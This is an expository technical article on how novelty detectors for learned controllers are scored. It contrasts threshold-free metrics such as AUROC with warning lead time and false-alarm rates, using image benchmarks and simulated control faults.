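# Benchmark Scores and Warning Lead Time in Evaluating Novelty Detectors for Learned Controllers

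## Novelty detectors for learned controllers, and the scores used to rate them

A learned controller is a control policy produced by training rather than written by an engineer. The training is often reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to favor those that earn a higher numerical reward. Once installed, the controller runs equipment in a closed loop, reading the sensors and choosing actions that affect the next readings. A novelty detector, which much of the literature calls an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, is a second program that monitors the same data and scores how much each input or moment differs from the training data. It raises an alarm when the score is high enough.

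Researchers mostly rank novelty detectors by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), usually on image datasets. Operators of a pumping station or a grid control room need warnings early enough to act on, and few false alarms.

### A pump controller outside its training range

*Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, De Paola and colleagues, 2025), a suite of simulated tasks for testing reinforcement learning, includes a town's water network. The controller reads the tank levels, pipe junction pressures, estimated total demand and time of day, and chooses which pumps to run. Its reward rises with the share of demand it meets and falls with the risk that a tank overflows. Over 20 simulated runs, the trained controller did better on these two measures combined than the network's default pump rules, and its results varied less.

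Suppose a controller like this runs a real station and takes a reading every 30 seconds. A water main cracks, and pressure at two junctions drops to a level that never occurred in training, while the tanks still look half full. The controller returns a pump combination for any readings, so it returns one for these too, and nothing in the output marks it as a guess. The combination may be fine, or it may drain the wrong tank, and then nobody finds out until a tank runs dry.

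In image classification, the usual term is silent failure, which *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) describes as a confident wrong prediction that is hard to detect. In a control loop, each action also shapes the next input, which is why *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a test framework for novelty detectors on reinforcement-learning data, does not simply reuse image benchmarks. A failing controller may not look erratic. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a thesis on robots, distinguishes between policies whose actions become inconsistent from one moment to the next and policies that act consistently but make no progress on the task. A pump controller that steadily runs the wrong pump is an example of the second kind.

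The controller can also cause the novelty itself. On a power grid, it may steer the network to operating points that human operators rarely used, where safety estimates fitted to the old data can stop holding. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) describes this as a feedback-induced shift. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, lists brittleness under rare disturbances and poor generalisation to unseen grid layouts among the problems holding back learned grid controllers.

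Few learned controllers have run real plant. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of controllers for heating and cooling, cites a count by Wang and Hong in which only 11% of the studies had reached a real building. One controller that did is BCOOLER, which ran the cooling plant of two commercial buildings and, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), beat the existing heuristic controller by 13% at one and 9% at the other. BCOOLER only recommends setpoints, and it hands control back to the old system when it has no safe action available. A novelty detector gives a plant another reason to hand back control, which is that the current readings do not resemble the controller's training data. This is weaker than evidence of danger, because the controller may cope with a heatwave hotter than any in its data and may fail in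 ordinary conditions.

### From score to alarm

Detectors differ mostly in where the score comes from. Five kinds recur on control data:

- A distance detector measures how far a reading lies from the average training reading, scaled by how much the sensors normally vary and move together (the Mahalanobis distance).
- A reconstruction detector trains a network to compress normal readings and rebuild them, and uses the size of the rebuilding error as the score.
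- A dynamics-model detector predicts the next reading from the current one and the controller's action, and scores the gap between the prediction and what happened.
- An ensemble-disagreement detector trains several such predictors on different resamples of the data and scores the spread among them, without checking any of them against what happened.
- An accumulated-deviation detector, such as the CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart of 1954, keeps a running total of deviations from normal, minus a fixed allowance per reading, and never lets the total fall below zero.

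As an example of the last kind, suppose a sensor error normally averages 1.0 and the allowance is 0.5. An error of 2.0 then adds 0.5 to the total. The next normal reading cancels that increase, but twenty errors of 2.0 in a row bring the total to 10.

Which kind of detector works best depends on the fault, and it is easy to guess wrong. When Mittag and colleagues simulated a stuck engine on a lunar lander, the best of their eight detectors was one that estimated how common each state was in normal running. The stuck engine soon pushed the lander into states it never normally reached. A dynamics model might seem the natural choice for this kind of fault, since it can detect when a command doesn't have the predicted effect, as when a pump jams and the tank level fails to rise. Across the nine fault types they tested, a dynamics-model detector did best on four, a detector built on rolling-window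 statistics on three, and the state-frequency detector on two.

An engineer turns a score into an alarm by picking a threshold and raising the alarm whenever the score reaches it. The threshold is usually set on normal data that the detector did not see during fitting. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a follow-up with fifteen detectors in six simulated environments, sets it for nearly all of them at the 95th percentile of normal scores, so that about 5% of normal time steps exceed it. For a pump station with 2,880 readings a day, that would be about 144 flagged readings on a day when nothing is wrong. A stricter rule sets the threshold at the highest score seen on held-out normal data, which gives fewer false alarms but later true ones. A deployed detector's operating point is the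 single threshold at which it runs, together with the resulting detection and false-alarm rates.

### ROC, AUROC, FPR95 and precision–recall

An imaginary detector gives scores of 1, 2, 3 and 5 to four normal readings and 4, 6, 7 and 8 to four novel ones. Lowering the threshold catches more of the novel readings but eventually flags normal ones too.

| Alarm when the score is at least | Novel readings caught | Normal readings flagged |
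| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 6 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 5 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 1 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The ROC curve (receiver operating characteristic) plots the share of novel readings caught against the share of normal readings flagged, over every possible threshold. AUROC is the area under that curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen novel reading scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so it can be calculated by counting pairs. Here, the four novel scores (4, 6, 7 and 8) and four normal scores (1, 2, 3 and 5) form 16 pairs. The novel scores 6, 7 and 8 each exceed all four normal scores, giving 12 correctly ordered pairs. The novel score 4 exceeds 1, 2 and 3 but not 5, giving 3 more. The AUROC is therefore 15/16, or about 0.94. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

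AUROC is appealing partly because nobody has to choose a threshold. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found no paper on the subject that omitted it.

FPR95 fixes the threshold low enough to catch 95% of the novel samples, then measures the share of normal samples flagged at that threshold. With only four novel samples, catching 95% means catching all four, so the threshold has to drop to 4. This flags the normal sample that scored 5, one of four normal samples, so FPR95 is 25%. Lower is better, and a detector with no skill scores about 95%.

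Papers disagree about which class counts as "positive", which can mislead anyone comparing published figures. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the image detector ODIN, treats normal samples as positive, so its FPR at 95% is the share of novel images that pass as normal when the detector accepts 95% of the normal ones. The two versions of FPR can differ a lot. If the normal score of 5 above were 6.5, catching every novel sample would still flag one normal sample in four, but accepting every normal sample would let through the novel samples scoring 4 and 6, which is half of the novel samples. AUROC is the same under either convention, but FPR95 and the precision–recall area are not. From here on, novel samples are the positive class.

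Precision is the share of flagged readings that are novel. Recall is the share of novel readings that are flagged, which is also the vertical axis of the ROC curve. The precision–recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold moves, and the area under it is called AUPR or AUPRC. A common way to compute this area is to go through the readings from the highest score to the lowest and average the precision at each novel one. In the example, those precisions are 1, 1, 1 and 4/5, which average 0.95.

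The precision–recall curve adds little on eight balanced samples, but it matters when novelty is rare, as it is on working equipment. A month of 30-second readings is 86,400 readings. If one two-hour fault accounts for 240 of them, and the detector catches 95% of those while flagging 5% of the rest, it flags 228 readings from the fault and 4,308 from normal running. That is an excellent point on a ROC curve, but the precision is only about 5%. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), a review of metrics, prefers the precision–recall curve for lopsided data because dividing false positives by a very large number of normal cases makes almost any count of them look small.

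A detector can have a respectable AUROC and still perform badly at its operating threshold, even when the classes are balanced. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN with a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They used one fixed threshold that flagged 5% of normal images. ODIN missed 4% of one set of unfamiliar pictures, where its AUROC was 0.99, and 51% of a set of house-number photographs, where its AUROC was 0.90. The researchers criticize benchmarks for often resetting the threshold for each test set. A deployed detector has one threshold, chosen before anyone knows what the novelty will look like.

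### Where the clock comes in

In the cracked main example, the main breaks at 02:00 and conditions leave the controller's training range, which is the onset. The detector raises its first alarm at 02:15, so the detection delay is 15 minutes. The failure occurs when the tank runs empty at 03:00, so the warning lead time, counted from first alarm to failure, is 45 minutes. A crew needs 20 minutes to close a valve, so the last useful moment for an alarm is 02:40. An alarm at 02:45 would still come before the failure, but too late for the crew to prevent it.

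The four novel scores among the same eight might cover the hour after the break, a quarter of an hour each, in the order 4, 6, 7, 8, as with a fault that builds up. The alarm then comes at 02:15 with the threshold at 6, but at 02:45 with the threshold at 8, which is five minutes too late. If the order is 8, 7, 6, 4 instead, the alarm comes at 02:00 under either threshold. The AUROC is 0.94 in all of these cases because it doesn't depend on when the scores occur or which threshold is chosen.

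People who build monitors for robots tend to list telling failed runs from successful ones and detecting failures early as separate requirements. *Progress Probes P²* (2026), which studies robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movement, includes both in its design objective. The two studies by Mittag and colleagues give conflicting evidence on whether a detector that is good at one is usually good at the other. The table gives AUROC and mean detection delay, in simulation steps, for six detectors that appear in both studies.

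| Detector | AUROC, lander only | Delay | AUROC, six environments | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ensemble dynamics model (PEDM) | 0.874 | 271.9 | 0.917 | 12.5 |
| Rolling-window statistics | 0.839 | 49.2 | 0.898 | 38.9 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 131.6 | 0.864 | 27.1 |
| Reconstruction (autoencoder) | 0.705 | 130.3 | 0.861 | 30.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 108.9 | 0.827 | 53.1 |
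| CUSUM | 0.495 | 145.5 | 0.740 | 182.5 |

On the lander, PEDM had the best AUROC of the eight detectors but was the slowest to raise an alarm. Its threshold was the highest score on held-out normal data, and after a fault its scores rose above normal but often stayed below the threshold until late in the run. The follow-up used the 95th-percentile threshold instead, and the delay fell to 12.5 steps. The change in threshold probably explains much of the drop but not all of it, because the follow-up averaged over only four fault types and left out delayed observations, one of the hardest faults on the lander.

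Across the eight detectors in the lander study, the rank correlation between high AUROC and short delay is about zero (−0.05). Across the fifteen in the follow-up it is about 0.80, but detectors with nearly equal AUROC can still have very different delays. A plain one-step dynamics model scored 0.911 and raised its alarm after 11.8 steps on average, while DEXTER+C, which runs a cumulative sum over window statistics, scored 0.900 and took 131.8 steps.

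Both studies count the steps since onset, not the time left before a failure. Both used simulated control data, whereas most published rankings come from image suites that sort their test sets into near-OOD (close to the training data) and far-OOD (obviously different). An operator choosing a detector from such a ranking needs to know whether ordering detectors by AUROC gives the same result as ordering them by useful warnings when each runs on a live stream at a single threshold.

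## What image benchmarks with near and far novelty measure

Many of those rankings come from OpenOOD, a free software package that runs novelty detectors on the same image datasets under the same rules. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced it with 35 methods. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) cleaned up the data, raised the number of methods to 40 and ran the smaller benchmarks three times instead of once. Researchers were still using it for new comparisons in 2026.

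### How the suite produces a score

Every detector in OpenOOD guards an image classifier, a network that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories. For the CIFAR-10 benchmark the network learns ten categories (airplane, bird, truck and so on) from 50,000 small photographs, and any picture of something outside the ten counts as novel. Near-OOD test sets look much like the training pictures but show other things. Far-OOD sets differ in appearance as well. Zhang and colleagues use these:

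| Training set | Near-OOD test sets | Far-OOD test sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (small photographs of other objects) | MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), Textures, Places365 (scenes) |
| ImageNet-1K (1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories) | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

For CIFAR-10, the researchers set aside 9,000 normal test images. The detector scores each of these and every image in a novel set, and the software computes the AUROC between the two groups of scores. It repeats this for each novel set, then averages the results separately over the near sets and the far sets. The averages are unweighted, so on ImageNet the 5,879 images in NINCO count as much as the 49,000 in SSB-hard. Any adjustable detector settings come from separate validation images, whose novel categories never appear in the test. Several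 earlier papers had tuned on the test images.

The division between near and far is less sharp than it looks in the table. Zhang and colleagues sorted the CIFAR-10 test sets by content. ImageNet covers too many subjects for that, so they sorted its test sets by how well existing detectors did on them. "Far" on ImageNet therefore means roughly "easy for current detectors", and some of the gap between near and far scores comes from the sorting itself. The 2022 version had classed iNaturalist and OpenImage-O as near. KNN, a detector that measures how far an image lies from its nearest training images in the network's internal features, scored 0.808 near and 0.980 far on ImageNet in 2022, and 0.711 and 0.902 in 2023. The change of test sets probably accounts for most of that drop.

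### Near against far

The 2023 scores below are AUROC values for six detectors that work on a trained classifier. MSP treats a low value of the classifier's highest category probability as a sign of novelty. TempScale does the same after softening the probabilities. ViM combines the network's internal features with its outputs, and ASH prunes and rescales the internal signals before scoring. The Mahalanobis detector applies the distance described earlier to internal features instead of sensor readings.

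| Detector | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | ImageNet-1K near | ImageNet-1K far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KNN | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ViM | 0.887 | 0.935 | 0.721 | 0.927 |
| TempScale | 0.881 | 0.910 | 0.771 | 0.876 |
| MSP | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

KNN had the best near-OOD score of any detector of this type on CIFAR-10 but ranked fifteenth of nineteen on ImageNet. ASH ranked sixteenth on CIFAR-10 and first on ImageNet. Across the nineteen detectors scored on both datasets, the rank correlation between near-OOD scores on the two is only about 0.28.

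Four of the nineteen detectors in this group do badly on both near-OOD and far-OOD images on ImageNet, and they produce nearly all of the agreement between the two scores. Among the other fifteen, the rank correlation between near and far is slightly negative, about −0.17. TempScale is third on near and thirteenth on far. The relationship is therefore weaker in this group than Zhang and colleagues describe. They call the two scores roughly proportional, so that progress on one tends to help the other. Anyone choosing a detector from the table would need to guess in advance whether the novelty will be subtle or gross.

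The best near-OOD result on ImageNet in 2023 was 0.822, from ASH on a network trained with AugMix, which adds distorted copies of the training pictures. The same pairing reached 0.961 on far-OOD. *AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is a fair guide to the size of current improvements. It builds on outlier exposure, which shows the classifier unrelated pictures during training and trains it to spread its predictions for them evenly over all categories. AOE lets these predictions stay somewhat uneven, so that a school bus may still look more like a truck than a cat. Compared with plain outlier exposure, it lowers FPR95 by 2.40% on near and 2.51% on far sets for CIFAR-10, by 0.64% and 9.11% for CIFAR-100, and by 2.02% and 2.10% for a 200-category version of ImageNet.

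### One network, 56 training recipes

Each of these scores depends on both the detector and the classifier, although the tables list it under the detector's name. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested how much the classifier matters. They took 56 versions of ResNet-50, a standard image network, all trained on the same ImageNet photographs. The networks differed only in their training recipe, and no recipe was designed for novelty detection. They ran 21 detectors on each network against eight novel sets. Five were the usual ones, and the others were digits, pictures of clothing, and synthetic images that imitate faults such as a broken sensor. They tuned each detector separately for each network, so settings carried over from another network cannot explain the results.

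| Training recipe | Classification accuracy | AUROC, mean of 21 detectors and 8 sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AugMix (distorted copies) | 77.6% | 0.897 |
| MixUp (blends pairs of pictures) | 77.6% | 0.841 |
| CutMix (pastes patches between pictures) | 78.6% | 0.797 |
| TorchVision 2 (a modern all-round recipe) | 80.9% | 0.743 |
| Strongest adversarial training | 54.6% | 0.706 |

The most accurate network in the study was thus one of the worst to build a detector on. Training recipes like MixUp, CutMix and TorchVision 2 push the network's internal features closer together and narrow the range of its outputs, which makes normal and novel images overlap. The general trend is weaker than these examples suggest. Below the accuracy of the original 2015-style network (76.2%), more accurate classifiers also tend to give better detection, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above it, the correlation is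 close to zero (−0.08).

Krumpl and colleagues also split the variation in AUROC by cause. The kind of novelty accounted for 34%, the particular pairing of recipe and detector for 21%, the recipe alone for 10%, and the detector alone, which is what a leaderboard ranks, for 7%. When they left out near-OOD, where all detectors struggle, the share of the pairing rose to 33%. Several detectors near the top, including ASH, scored their best or almost their best on the original network, on which their inventors had probably developed them. GRAM, a 2020 method that compares statistics from many layers of the network, lost only 0.017 on average when the recipe changed.

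A detector that reads a controller's internal signals would presumably have this sensitivity too, and would need to be evaluated again whenever the controller is retrained. The five kinds of detector described earlier can avoid dependence on those signals by using only sensor readings, although a retrained controller will still steer the plant into different states.

### What a control stream has and the suite lacks

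An image suite settles in advance several things that vary on working equipment:

- The samples are independent. Two pump readings taken 30 seconds apart are nearly copies, and twenty high scores in a row may be one event.
- The classes are roughly balanced. On ImageNet, 45,000 normal test images face 49,000 from SSB-hard, so about half the pile is novel. Even with the much smaller NINCO the share is 12%. The two-hour fault in a month of pump readings made up 0.3%.
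- Nothing has an onset. Each picture is wholly novel or wholly normal, and the set it came from decides which. A slow leak has no such edge.
- Nothing fails. A misclassified picture leads to no later event, so there is no moment from which to count a warning lead time backwards.
- The classifier's answer has no effect on the next picture, so nothing in the suite corresponds to a control loop.

The kind of novelty differs too. OpenOOD's standard benchmarks define novelty by category, so a bottle is novel to a network trained only on airplanes, birds and trucks. A pump controller has no categories and instead encounters lower pressure, hotter days and drifting sensors. The image field calls this covariate shift, a change in conditions that leaves the right answer intact. Zhang and colleagues ran a second version of the ImageNet test that also counted corrupted, restyled and freshly collected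 photographs of the usual thousand categories as normal, because a blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog. The near-OOD AUROC of most detectors fell by more than 0.10, and MSP's fell from 0.760 to 0.608, not far above chance.

In that test, flagging a blurred image of a dog counts as a mistake, but at a pumping station, whether a flag is a mistake would depend on whether the controller still works well in the new conditions.

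### Novel inputs and wrong outputs

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a runtime monitor should be judged on whether it flags the inputs that one particular model gets wrong, which they call out-of-model-scope detection. As with the controller in a heatwave, novelty and error need not coincide. They also doubt that "novel" has a clear meaning. One of their CIFAR-10 classifiers got 93.7% of the original test pictures right, and 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% after they brightened the pictures by factors of two, three and four, with no clear point at which the pictures stopped being normal.

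In their main experiment, they paired each of three training sets with nine novel or altered test sets and used two networks, for a total of 54 scenarios. They then simulated a perfect novelty detector by reading off the true labels, and counted how many of the classifier's errors it would have caught. In the 18 scenarios with new categories, the median share caught was below 93%. The errors it missed were familiar pictures that the classifier got wrong. With altered brightness, blur or deliberately deceptive pictures, the perfect detector missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers.

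The share of errors that a novelty detector misses depends heavily on how common novelty is, so the result is worse for a live system than it looks. Suppose a classifier is 95% accurate on normal pictures and gets every novel picture wrong. On 10,000 normal and 10,000 novel pictures it makes 10,500 errors, and a perfect novelty detector catches 10,000 of them, or 95%. On 10,000 normal and only 100 novel pictures it makes 600 errors, and the same detector catches 100, or 17%.

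Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors across the 54 scenarios, once on novelty and once on errors, with different results. Outside-the-Box, which flags any image whose internal features fall outside the range seen in training, was clearly the most cautious of the six when judged on errors caught, but it did not stand out on novelty. For detectors that need a threshold, the researchers chose the threshold that best balanced precision and recall. This requires labeled novel examples, so these are best-case figures.

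In the 2026 study, Krumpl and colleagues measured how well three detectors separate normal pictures that the classifier gets right from normal pictures that it gets wrong. GRAM scored 0.50, which is chance level, although it tells novel pictures from normal ones with an AUROC of about 0.90. MSP scored 0.85, but its AUROC for novelty fell from 0.91 to 0.68 when the normal pictures in the comparison were ones the classifier had got wrong. So a detector can recognize novel pictures well but fail to detect classifier errors, and one that detects errors well tends to mistake hard normal pictures for novel ones.

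Applying this to a controller takes some care because actions, unlike pictures, have no correct labels against which to count errors. An action's quality may only become clear half an hour later, for example when a tank runs dry. The evaluator therefore has to define failure first, and may then have very few failures to count. Guérin and colleagues found that fitting Outside-the-Box only on training pictures that the classifier got right raised the share of errors it caught from 0.75 to 0.77, with almost no loss of precision. The equivalent for a controller, which also takes little effort, would be to fit the detector only on runs that went well.

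### Scores that ignore the threshold

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also object that AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it cannot show whether there is room for a threshold between the normal and novel ones. Suppose one detector gives every normal image 0.49 and every novel image 0.51, and another gives them 0 and 1. Both have an AUROC of 1, but a slight drift in the first detector's scores could put every image on the same side of the threshold.

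Their replacement is the area under the threshold curve, or AUTC. It needs scores between 0 and 1. As the threshold t moves from 0 to 1, the false-positive rate FPR(t) falls and the share of novel samples missed, FNR(t), rises. AUTC is the average of the areas under these two curves:

AUTC = ½ (∫ FPR(t) dt + ∫ FNR(t) dt)

A lower AUTC is better. The first area equals the mean score of the normal samples, and the second equals 1 minus the mean score of the novel ones, so AUTC measures the gap between the two means. The detector with scores of 0.49 and 0.51 gets an AUTC of 0.49, hardly better than the 0.5 of a detector with no gap. The detector with scores of 0 and 1 gets a perfect 0.

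AUTC depends on how scores are rescaled, which is a weakness because many detectors produce scores with no upper limit that must be rescaled first. The eight example readings used earlier (normal 1, 2, 3 and 5, novel 4, 6, 7 and 8) give an AUTC of 0.25 when rescaled so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. If the top novel score is 29 instead of 8, the other readings crowd together near 0 and the AUTC worsens to 0.34, even though the detector flags the same readings as before at every threshold up to 8. AUTC also gives equal weight to all thresholds, including those no operator would use. It is a useful check on the margin around a threshold, but the detection and false-alarm rates at the chosen operating point still have to be reported separately.

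Test sets are also finite. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* warns that this can make the standard metrics too optimistic, and proposes corrected versions of AUROC and FPR95 that are conservative with a stated probability. A threshold set at the 95th percentile of 1,000 normal samples should flag 5% of later normal samples, but if the samples are independent, the true rate will typically be between 4% and 6%. Neighboring readings in a control stream resemble each other, so each carries less information and the uncertainty is larger.

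### What the shared test does well

The best argument for OpenOOD is how inconsistently researchers tested detectors before it. Yang and colleagues complained that some papers reported results only on data sets where their method did well. Scores on some benchmarks were already above 99%, where a further gain of 0.2 points means nothing. Zhang and colleagues then charted the test settings of more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent pattern. Some papers used novel images with obvious processing artifacts, which a detector can spot without learning anything about the images' content.

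A common test with public code also makes mistakes easier to find, including mistakes in the test itself. On CIFAR-10, the detector MCD, which trains on extra outlier pictures, had a near-OOD AUROC of 0.257 in the 2022 paper, far worse than guessing. Its score rose to 0.910 in 2023, after Zhang and colleagues replaced the outlier pictures, some of which were not novel. GRAM was near the bottom of the 2023 table but ranked among the best methods when Krumpl and colleagues tested it with code closer to the inventors' own. The two GRAM results also come from different test sets, but they are a reason to check the implementation before dropping a method over a poor score.

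A threshold-free score also lets sites that tolerate different numbers of false alarms, such as a hospital and a water company, start from the same table of results. Running the benchmark takes little computing time for most detectors. In the 2022 tests on the CIFAR-100 benchmark, MSP needed 77 seconds and most detectors that work on an already trained classifier took a few minutes at most, while one that required its own training took over nine hours.

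The suite reliably identifies weak detectors. On near-OOD ImageNet, the bottom four of the nineteen scored between 0.497 and 0.617, and the lowest two were at chance. The top eight scored between 0.759 and 0.782. A change of training recipe or a move from near to far novelty can easily outweigh differences this small, so an evaluator can use the table to shorten a list of candidates but needs other data to rank the rest.

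## Whether a high benchmark score carries over to live control data

A direct test would rank the same detectors on an image suite such as OpenOOD and on data from a control loop, then compare the two rankings. Nobody seems to have done this, and Mittag and colleagues describe no such study in their review of image and control benchmarks. The evidence is therefore indirect, and comes from researchers who moved a set of detectors between control tasks, or between a simulator and real equipment. If rankings differ a good deal between two control datasets, a ranking made on photographs is unlikely to predict either of them better than they predict each other.

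On that evidence, detector rankings carry over only partly. The weakest detectors on one control dataset usually do poorly on another, but the order of the better ones changes, and so does the share of faults they catch at a fixed false-alarm rate.

The direct test is probably missing because many image detectors cannot run on a pump station. MSP and TempScale, for example, use a classifier's category probabilities, and a pump controller has no categories. The Mahalanobis distance has been tested on both images and control data. It ranked among the bottom four of nineteen detectors on near-OOD ImageNet, sixth of eight on the lunar lander, and twelfth of fifteen in the follow-up study. The similar rankings may be a coincidence, because the detector measures distances between a network's internal features on images and between sensor readings on the lander.

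Researchers began building control benchmarks in 2021. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, altered standard reinforcement-learning environments and tried to detect the change with a recurrent network that predicts future states. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, changed the physics of some environments and corrupted the images in others, and found that ensembles worked best of three methods. In 2023, Haider and colleagues introduced PEDM, the ensemble dynamics model, which tied with Danesh and Fern's network on the older environments and beat it on new ones with altered physics. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, objected that the injected faults were too simple. Most were either a constant change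 or fresh random noise at every step, whereas a smudge on a camera lens produces a run of similar errors. They added noise in which each error depends on earlier ones and found that existing detectors missed it. Their detector, DEXTER, which extracts many statistics from each sensor's recent history, did better, and its cumulative-sum version, DEXTER+C, needed fewer steps to raise an alarm. On the faults that Mittag and colleagues chose, PEDM scored slightly higher than DEXTER (0.917 against 0.905), and DEXTER+C took 131.8 steps to raise an alarm, compared with 46.4 for plain DEXTER. Some of the disagreement may come from differences in implementation, but the choice of faults clearly matters.

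### The lunar lander test

Mittag and colleagues released OOD-RL-Bench in July 2026 with one worked example, in which a neural network controller lands a simulated spacecraft. At each step the controller reads eight numbers (position, velocity, tilt, rate of turn, and whether each leg touches the ground) and picks one of four engine commands. The researchers fitted eight detectors to 30 normal runs, then made 20 faulty runs for each of nine faults. A run lasts 500 steps and the fault starts at step 166, leaving 334 steps to detect it. The researchers added five of the faults to the recorded readings after the flight. They applied the other four, which affect the engines and motion, during the flight, so the controller reacted to them and flew to places it would not otherwise have reached.

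For each fault, the table lists the detector with the highest AUROC, its mean delay in steps, and the detector with the shortest delay.

| Fault | Highest AUROC | Its delay | Shortest delay | AUROC of the fastest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random noise on every sensor | 0.999 (rolling-window statistics) | 0.1 | 0.1 (same) | 0.999 |
| Sensors drop to zero at random | 0.998 (rolling-window statistics) | 0.9 | 0.9 (same) | 0.998 |
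| Sensor values shuffled in time | 0.999 (rolling-window statistics) | 0.0 | 0.0 (same) | 0.999 |
| All readings jump to a new range | 0.997 (state frequency) | 0.0 | 0.0 (Mahalanobis) | 0.981 |
| Every movement larger than normal | 0.927 (PEDM) | 297.3 | 26.9 (rolling-window statistics) | 0.899 |
| Stuck engine | 0.919 (state frequency) | 45.3 | 32.1 (Mahalanobis) | 0.889 |
| Movements grow larger over 200 steps | 0.869 (PEDM) | 326.1 | 81.3 (rolling-window statistics) | 0.799 |
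| Readings arrive several steps late | 0.697 (PEDM) | 322.8 | 72.6 (rolling-window statistics) | 0.533 |
| Movement larger only when the main engine fires | 0.636 (PEDM) | 334.0 | 145.9 (CUSUM) | 0.470 |

When a detector never raised an alarm, the researchers recorded a delay of 334 steps. So on the main-engine fault, the detector with the best AUROC raised no alarm in any of the 20 runs. This is an extreme case of the earlier pattern, in which PEDM had the best average AUROC but the longest average delay.

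PEDM can have a high AUROC and still miss a fault because its threshold is the highest score on held-out normal data. Suppose the score is about 1 on almost all of those normal steps but reaches 9 once, during a hard landing, so the threshold is 9. A fault that raises the score to 4 and keeps it there gives an AUROC close to 1, because 4 is higher than nearly every normal score, but it never sets off the alarm.

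The researchers did not compare the delays at equal false-alarm rates. Most of the other detectors used a high percentile of normal scores as the threshold, which allows some false alarms, and these shorten the measured delay. An alarm that goes off at random on 5% of steps will first go off about 20 steps after the onset on average, regardless of the fault. CUSUM's result on the main-engine fault may be an example. Its AUROC of 0.470 is slightly worse than guessing, so there is little reason to think the fault triggered its alarms.

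The objection was right about PEDM. When Mittag and colleagues gave nearly every detector the same false-alarm rate in the follow-up, PEDM became faster than rolling-window statistics. The lander result is therefore poor evidence that detectors with a high AUROC are slow. The follow-up delays also need careful interpretation, because at a 5% false-alarm rate a useless detector would also appear fast. An evaluator can check for this by timing the first alarm on runs with no fault, counting from the same step.

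AUROC alone can also be misleading on the lander. The state-frequency detector had an AUROC of 0.919 on the stuck engine, but at the threshold that caught 95% of the faulty steps, it also flagged 51% of the clean ones (FPR95).

One detector, which estimates how quickly nearby trajectories move apart (Lyapunov divergence), scored much lower when the researchers controlled for time. When they compared its scores after the fault with its scores earlier in the same run, its AUROC was 0.901, close to PEDM's 0.935. But a score can rise as a landing proceeds, with or without a fault. The researchers therefore compared each step after the fault began with the same step of a clean run that started identically. The detector's AUROC fell to 0.539, and PEDM's fell to 0.874. All the AUROC figures in the table use this stricter comparison.

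### Near and far novelty in a control loop

Image benchmarks distinguish near from far novelty, and a rough equivalent in a control loop is whether individual readings remain plausible. By this test, random sensor noise is far novelty, and the best AUROC for it is 0.999. Late readings and the main-engine fault are near novelty, with best AUROCs of 0.697 and 0.636. Each late reading is a real state of the lander from a few steps earlier. The main-engine fault makes the lander move too far after one particular command, and its motion is otherwise normal.

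A fault can be easy to detect even when every reading is plausible. Shuffling a sensor's values in time keeps each value within its usual range, but the sequence then jumps in ways no spacecraft could move, and rolling-window statistics detect it almost perfectly. Faults are hard to detect when short sequences look normal too. To detect late readings, for example, a detector has to check whether the lander's motion matches what the engines were doing.

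Nasvytis and colleagues instead call a fault sensory if it changes only what the controller observes, and semantic if it changes how the environment behaves. This distinction helps in deciding what to repair, but it does not predict how hard a fault is to detect. Late readings are sensory and hard to detect, while larger movements are semantic and fairly easy.

Fault size also affects AUROC. Mittag and colleagues tested PEDM on five sizes of the fault that enlarges every movement. Its AUROC was 0.608 when movements were 15% larger than normal and 0.927, the figure in the table, when they were 120% larger. An average AUROC over nine faults therefore depends on how large the researchers made each one, just as an average over image sets depends on which sets the researchers included.

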